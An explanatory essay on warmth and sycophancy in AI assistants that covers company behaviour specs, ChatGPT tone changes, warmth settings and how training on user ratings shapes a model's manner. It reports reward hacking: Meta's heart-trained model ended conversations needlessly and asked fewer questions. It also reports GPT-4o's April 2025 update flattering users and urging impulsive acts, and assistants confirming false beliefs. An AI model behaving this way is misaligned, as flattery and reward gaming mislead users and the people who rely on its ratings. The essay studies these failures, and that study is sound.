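Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both treat care as more than a tone. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude. Amanda Askell, its primary author, wrote much of *Claude's constitution* with Carlsmith. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Askell discussed its treatment of sycophancy and said that Claude can tell someone something hard to hear if it isn't harsh, calling this "a way of exemplifying care for the person". Askell also said that people across cultures dislike manipulation and like others to look out for them without being paternalistic. Those preferences rule out both flattery and condescension. In the instructions for its own apps, Anthropic still uses a trait, "a warm tone", but adds acts such as pushing back constructively.

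The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, illustrates the difference between warmth and excessive closeness with a user who feels "a little lonely tonight" (OpenAI, 2025). In the approved reply, the assistant says it is sorry, offers to talk about the feeling or about something else, and asks what would help most. In the rejected reply, the assistant says it wishes it could hold the user and that talking to them makes it happy. The approved reply is warm, but it lets the user decide what kind of support they want.

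OpenAI replaced that approach to style a year later. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care now means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, and the assistant's style should now adapt to what people prefer.

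OpenAI's guidance is firmer about substance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against two opposite errors. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need its abilities, while one that privately decides what they "really" want risks paternalism. The first error resembles flattery, and the second resembles over-accommodation because the model substitutes its own idea of the person for what they said.

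Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that OpenAI also removed references to kindness and loving humanity, which he says were never matters of style. His objection is partly valid for perceived responsiveness. OpenAI's definition of care covers attention and reliability, which are close to contingency, but users can't see concern that a model never expresses. However, an assistant that attends to a distressed person's circumstances will often have to say something kind. How the change affects conversations is unknown, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

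### A year of changes to ChatGPT's tone

OpenAI has also adjusted ChatGPT's manner repeatedly since it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces later entries, include these changes from 2026:

| Date | Model | Change that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone to the context |
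| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded, with the most important information first |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better follow-up tone and fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer overly long replies |
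| 29 October | GPT-6 in Chat | More concise, with less "overly flattering language" |

OpenAI made the January change through a system prompt. Nineteen days later it made the same model more measured, though it didn't say that one change corrected the other. It said the March update to GPT-5.3 Instant was a response to user feedback, and that problems of tone and relevance "don't always show up in benchmarks". The October update covers free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and people who aren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only in the fallback model they use after reaching their message limit.

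The notes show that a company with very many users has not settled on one level of warmth. Several of the changes concern fit more than warmth, such as adapting tone to the context and putting the important information first. The notes include no ratings from before and after the changes, so they can't show whether people felt better understood.

### Letting users set the level

Another answer is to let users choose how warm the assistant sounds. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that OpenAI announced controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji on 19 December 2025. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists More, Default and Less as the options for warmth. The choice applies to the current chat and new ones, and is meant to change ChatGPT's manner but not its capabilities. The setting combines with a base style, and TechRadar's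 *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* listed seven at the time, including Friendly, Efficient and Cynical. Its reviewer could make ChatGPT sound like anything from a human resources department to an overly dramatic friend.

A warmth setting works well because people differ in how much warmth they like. Whether an assistant is over-accommodating depends on the recipient's judgement, so the recipient is in a good position to correct it, and someone who dislikes endearments can change the setting instead of arguing with the assistant. A user who has turned warmth up also knows why the assistant is so friendly, so they may have less reason to suspect a sales tactic. The warmth becomes even weaker evidence of care, but a user who asked for it may not mind.

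It works less well when one person wants different things from different conversations. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders for eight aspects of a chatbot's personality. Participants set all eight before each conversation and could then change one at each turn. They discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and how to lead a difficult team. Their preferences varied between tasks, although they wanted the chatbot to be engaging, decent and helpful in all three. Some kept their settings steady, while others adjusted them during the conversation. The scenarios were imaginary and the sliders invited people to experiment, so the study may overstate how often users would adjust a real product. Still, a student who chooses "Less" for help with wifi may not want that setting on the night they lose their dissertation, and is unlikely to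 change it before asking for help.

"More" and "Less" are also relative to a default that changes, so someone who chose "More" in early January 2026 could have had a different assistant by mid-February without adjusting the setting. A warmth control can't make replies depend more on what the user wrote. If a warm assistant overlooks the recycle bin, turning down its warmth may only produce a shorter reply with the same mistake. A developer who offers several levels should check the accuracy of each, because prompts for warmth reduced accuracy in some of Ibrahim and colleagues' tests.

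### Testing a persona before release

A developer can do much of the testing without recruiting users. The IT help desk could collect 100 real messages, remove personal details, and generate replies from four versions: the default model, a mild trait prompt, a strong trait prompt and the conditional prompt. Staff would mark whether each reply solves the problem. Separate judges would see each reply beside four messages on the same topic, such as four from students who lost files, and pick the one it answers. Guessing would give 25% correct, so a higher score means the replies contain something specific to their messages. The developer should also score every version's warmth on the same scale to learn how far each prompt moved the model from its default.

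A trial with users would then randomly assign people to one of the four versions for twenty sessions. Each person would do both practical and emotional tasks, with ratings after the first session and the twentieth. The measures need to stay separate:

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Warmth | A rating of how warm and friendly the assistant was |
| Responsiveness | Separate ratings of feeling understood, respected and cared for |
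| Excess | Fowler and colleagues' nonaccommodation items |
| Task success, practical | Whether the problem was solved, checked against a known answer |
| Task success, emotional | Whether the person got what they said beforehand they wanted, such as advice or a chance to talk |

Suppose the strong prompt raises warmth but makes users feel less understood. If judges can still match its replies to users' messages as easily as before, the problem is how users interpret the warm manner. If the judges do worse too, the warmth has displaced specific content. If users feel less understood only at the twentieth session, that would suggest they have learned to discount the warmth or have tired of it. If they feel less understood only during practical tasks, that would favour making the assistant warm only in some situations over making it less warm everywhere.

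The trial would have to be large. A common rule of thumb is that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions requires 16/*d*² people per version. A difference like the one in *Mind the Style* (0.36) would need about 123 people per version, and a small one (0.2) would need 400. Kirk and colleagues lost a tenth of their participants over four weeks, so the developer would need to recruit nearly 450 per version, or about 1,800 in all, to detect a small difference. Comparing effects between practical and emotional tasks could require more people. A smaller organisation might test only the default and the conditional prompt, and treat anything short of a large difference as unresolved.

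The results apply only to the model that the developer tested. OpenAI's updates of 10 February and 28 May 2026 changed the models' style in the API as well as in ChatGPT, so the default style beneath a company's prompt could have changed even if the prompt hadn't. Rerunning the 100 messages after each update would show whether the replies had changed enough to justify another trial.

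## Training on user ratings of warmth

A model's default manner comes largely from training, and companies base part of that training on how people rate its replies. If raters prefer a warm reply to one that fits the user better, training can make the model warmer and less responsive, even though nobody asked for that.

### From a rating to a habit

Some ratings are comparisons, in which a person reads two replies to the same message and picks one. Others are clicks on a thumbs-up or a heart by someone using the product. People rate only a small share of replies, so the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. For comparisons, a common method gives reply A a score *a* and reply B a score *b*, and takes the probability that a person prefers B to be:

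1 / (1 + exp(*a* − *b*))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 for B gives 73%.

The predicted ratings then serve as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has the language model write replies to a prompt, scores them, and updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves.

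This process can turn raters' slight preference into a habit of the model. Companies often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, training that runs to its optimum multiplies the odds of writing B rather than A by exp((*b* − *a*)/β). Suppose B's score is 0.1 higher, so raters choose B only 52.5% of the time. If β is 0.02, a model that wrote A and B equally often before training would write B 99% of the time afterward. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a sympathetic phrase that raters only slightly prefer could end up in nearly every reply, where it would no longer be evidence that the model has grasped the problem.

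### Two replies and a rating question

Warmth is easy for a model to produce, because a compliment or an exclamation mark can follow almost any message. Responding to what a particular user said is harder, because the model has to find the detail that matters and use it correctly.

Raters also notice comfort easily. Chi and colleagues asked lay readers to look for particular behaviours. In 86% of the cases where both clinically trained raters had found soothing, most readers found it too, compared with 67% for reframing. Readers also reported soothing in 41% of the cases where both trained raters agreed there was none. Contingency is harder to check, especially for a paid rater who is reading someone else's conversation and may not know which detail mattered to the user.

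The following illustration uses invented scores. Reply A is specific and plain, and reply B is general and warm. A rater's overall score is a weighted average of contingency and warmth.

| Reply | Contingency | Warmth | Equal weights | Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, B scores higher, so training makes replies like B more common. With a weight of 0.8 on contingency and 0.2 on warmth, A scores higher. The two replies tie when the weight on contingency is 0.6.

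A rater may care about contingency but struggle to see it. Suppose raters perceive only half the difference in contingency, so that A seems to score 0.7 and B 0.5. A then wins only if raters give contingency a weight of more than 0.75. Raters who give it a weight of 0.7 would choose B, but would have chosen A if they had seen the full difference.

The wording of the rating question helps set these weights. "Which assistant was nicer to talk to?" favours B, while "Which reply dealt better with this person's problem?" favours A. People who click a heart aren't asked a question, so they decide for themselves what to reward.

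### Meta's training on "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on heart reactions from users of its Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About one reply in 1,000 gets one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning to the chatbot. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-ups was 5%.

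Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and compared them in live use with at least a million prompts each.

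| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The model's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but its replies stayed about the same length. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts exploited this pattern and started ending conversations unnecessarily. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

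Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The untrained version and the high-scoring one both offer to talk, but only the untrained one ends with "What's on your mind?" The high-scoring reply adds that tough times are temporary and lists resources. Fewer questions could harm responsiveness more than extra goodbyes, because an assistant often has to ask before it can tailor its help.

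The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, even though people gave hearts to factual answers that seemed correct, which suggests it had learned more about tone than about factual accuracy.

The experiment is limited evidence about responsiveness because Han and colleagues didn't ask users whether they felt understood, and the helpfulness scores came from another reward model. They consider the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthy compromise because it gained hearts, lost little helpfulness, and avoided the repeated goodbyes. It still produced "bye" almost three times as often as the version without hearts.

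### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had trouble with thumbs-up data in ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. It didn't report testing the thumbs data separately, so the contribution of that data is unknown.

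OpenAI's checks before release also failed to stop the update. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up rates, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the same kind of feedback it had used in training. A company that never trains a model can make a similar mistake by testing several prompts and keeping whichever gets the most thumbs-ups.

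OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That is one of four problems that can make user ratings a poor guide for training. The other three are that warmth may raise ratings of unrelated qualities, be rewarded where users didn't want it, and come with agreement that users mistake for understanding.

### A halo from warmth

A friendly manner can create a good general impression, or halo, that raises ratings of everything else. Ratings of usefulness would then partly measure friendliness. The evidence for this is mixed. In the steering trials, warmth made an assistant seem more personalised than it was, but hardly more helpful.

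*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) also provides evidence against a broad halo effect. In the study, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's reply that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to their ratings of the reply's quality or their willingness to use the assistant again.

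Style did affect one result. Replies that took the user's side increased trust in the assistant's integrity, but by less when the style was warm. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that people become suspicious when praise and agreement come together.

A halo effect may therefore influence users' judgements about the relationship more than their judgements about practical value. If so, training on answers to "Did it understand you?" is riskier than training on answers to "Did it solve your problem?", even though the first question seems closer to responsiveness.

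### Ratings taken too early

Most training data record what people think of a reply soon after reading it. Kirk and colleagues conclude that these early ratings overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run, because the warm versions' lead in engagement shrank over the month.

The early appeal of emotional conversations faded too. Over the whole month, people rated the assistant's helpfulness 4.3 points lower on a 100-point scale in emotional conversations than in policy conversations. Meta's hearts tended to cluster in emotional and personal conversations, so a company that trains on hearts may be learning most from the conversations whose appeal fades fastest.

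Ratings collected later aren't always lower. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal dilemmas with an assistant in 12 sessions over three weeks. One version agreed with the user, while a neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side. People felt more understood by both versions over time, and the increase was steeper with the version that agreed.

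In the steering trials, by contrast, perceived understanding fell. The trials differed in the model, the topics, the questions asked and the behaviour they varied. Kirk and colleagues changed how strongly the assistant sought a relationship, while Ibrahim and colleagues changed whether it agreed with the user. The results may differ because people tire of displays of friendship but not of being told they are right.

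### Warmth rewarded where nobody wanted it

Ratings from people who want warmth can affect how a model treats people who don't. In Meta's live test, heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Someone asking how to freeze a spreadsheet row rarely gives a heart to any answer.

The training data counted every reply without a heart as a zero, whether the user found it cloying or found it useful but didn't react. If practical users almost never give hearts, extra warmth barely lowers the score in their conversations, and it may raise the score in emotional ones. Training would then do little to stop the model from using the same warm manner in both.

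Meta's reward model took up to ten turns of the conversation into account, so it could learn to treat different situations differently. But this can fail. People liked goodbyes at the end of a conversation, but the trained model also used them in response to greetings and unclear messages. Han and colleagues don't report whether practical answers also became too cheerful.

Users can record dislike with a thumbs-down, but averaging everyone's ratings can still hide it. Suppose added warmth raises the rating by 0.1 for 70% of users and lowers it by 0.2 for the other 30%. The average rises by 0.01, so training favours the warmer manner even though 30% of users like it less.

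### Agreement that feels like understanding

An assistant that takes the user's side can make them feel understood, even when it has overlooked much of the problem. Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of such agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

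Across the three experiments, people rated the quality of the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher. In the experiment with real conflicts, they were more willing to use the endorsing chatbot again. They also became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

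The experiments had no neutral version, so part of this preference could have been a dislike of disapproval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gave 500 people short conversations with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all with the same instructions about tone. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the agreeing assistant. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

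The three assistants may not have been equally warm, despite the instructions about tone. A second step removed validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, and may have removed some sympathy along with the agreement. The result still shows that a developer who selects for how understood users feel may end up selecting for agreement.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' warning-label experiment, everyone talked to a chatbot that took their side in a conflict. Some people saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them and validate them even when they were wrong. The warning reduced their trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but had no detectable effect on how responsive they felt it was. It also didn't reliably make them less convinced that they were right or more willing to repair the conflict.

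This fits poorly with the discounting argument, which predicts that validation should count for less when people know they would get it anyway. The banner said only that the chatbot "may" agree, and users could still have felt understood because its replies dealt with the details of their conflict. But *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people responded favourably to a computer's flattery even when they knew it was insincere. Warning raters about sycophancy is therefore probably not enough to make their ratings safe for training.

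Data from everyday use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so a broader definition of quality didn't fully solve the problem.

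### Asking better questions

The simplest remedy is to ask users what the assistant understood. For example, a company could replace "Did you feel understood?" with "Which detail of your situation did this reply use, and did it get it right?" Users are the best judges of whether an assistant has misread their situation.

Users are less reliable at judging their own side of an argument. Even when Chi and colleagues asked lay readers about specific behaviours, the readers missed many cases of endorsing. Two language models did better, showing moderate to substantial agreement with the average of the clinically trained raters. A company could therefore ask users about facts and have trained raters or a tested model check replies for endorsing. Chi and colleagues tested this kind of scoring as a way to evaluate replies, so their results don't show what would happen if a company trained a model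 to raise the scores.

A swap test measures contingency more directly. A judge scores how well a reply fits the message that drew it, then how well it fits messages from other users:

swap score = fit to this message − average fit to the other messages

In the clinic example, suppose the plain reply scores 0.8 for the user with the biopsy and averages 0.2 for other people waiting for news. Its swap score is the difference, 0.6. If the warm reply scores 0.5 for that user and averages 0.45 for the others, its swap score is only 0.05 because, however pleasant it is, it would suit the others almost as well.

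The other messages in the comparison should need different answers from the original message. Otherwise, correct instructions for freezing a spreadsheet row would lose points for suiting everyone who asks how to do it. A model could also raise its swap score by repeating the user's details without using them. "Your dad had a biopsy two weeks ago and the clinic promised results by Friday" fits only one message, but doesn't help with the phone call. The test also needs a separate check that the reply is correct and useful.

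### Changing when and how warmth counts

A company could also ask for ratings later, when users know how the advice turned out. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It didn't say in that statement how it would measure long-term satisfaction or whether the change worked.

Delaying the rating should help most when users come to regret what they did. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it. Some said things like "it wasn't me". These users might rate the assistant much lower that evening than when they first read the draft. But in about 50 other cases, users had adopted false beliefs that the assistant confirmed, and most still held those beliefs. Their later ratings could be just as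 favourable as their first.

Another remedy is to penalise warmth above a set limit. In the two-reply example, suppose the limit is 0.5 and a reply loses *k* points for every point of warmth above it. Reply B is 0.4 over the limit, so with equal weights its score falls from 0.65 to 0.65 − 0.4*k*, and reply A wins if *k* is above 0.25. The steering trials give some support for a limit, because a moderate dose of warmth was the most appealing. However, a single limit would be too low for some grieving users and too high for some database administrators.

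Meta tried a blunter version by reducing the weight on hearts, which limited the gaming but didn't eliminate it. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. In the example, warmth might count only if contingency reaches 0.6. With equal weights, reply B would then score 0.20, while reply A would keep its 0.55. A warm reply could still win, but only if it also fitted the user's message. Unlike a limit on warmth, this rule wouldn't penalize a specific reply for being very kind.

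Measuring outcomes after the conversation avoids some of these difficulties. An IT help desk can record whether the student's phone connected, and a clinic could ask whether the caller got a date for the results. Emotional conversations rarely have a clear result. Han and colleagues propose retention or trust as future signals, although they note that retention is hard to predict from individual replies. The steering trials suggest that retention would also be a poor measure of benefit.

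Companies can also test for faults that user ratings might miss. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests looked good.

### When ratings would correct the problem

If warmth made people feel less understood, they should rate warm replies lower, and training should make the model less warm. This is a serious objection to the idea that ratings produce too much warmth, and in some conditions it is right. Ratings should correct excess warmth when the rater is the person the reply was for, has already felt the drawback, and can express it in the rating. For example, someone who gets a cheerful non-answer about a database setting can click thumbs-down at once. If many users do this, and the reward model can distinguish questions like this from requests for comfort, training should reduce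 the cheerfulness where it annoys people.

Training on ratings can't correct a drawback that the ratings don't reflect. A paid rater may read one warm reply and never see the same sympathy repeated in the next twenty. A user may enjoy agreement and never learn what the assistant left out. Others may dislike the manner but have only a button for positive feedback, or belong to a minority whose ratings disappear in the average. Training can then make replies less contingent on what the user says while ratings rise. OpenAI decided to withdraw its GPT-4o update even though users had rated it well in testing.

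Even if training on ratings worked perfectly, it would correct only the manner that people had rated. If it had already brought the default model to the most appealing level of warmth, an instruction to be warm could not help. Good training on ratings could therefore make instructed warmth more likely to backfire.
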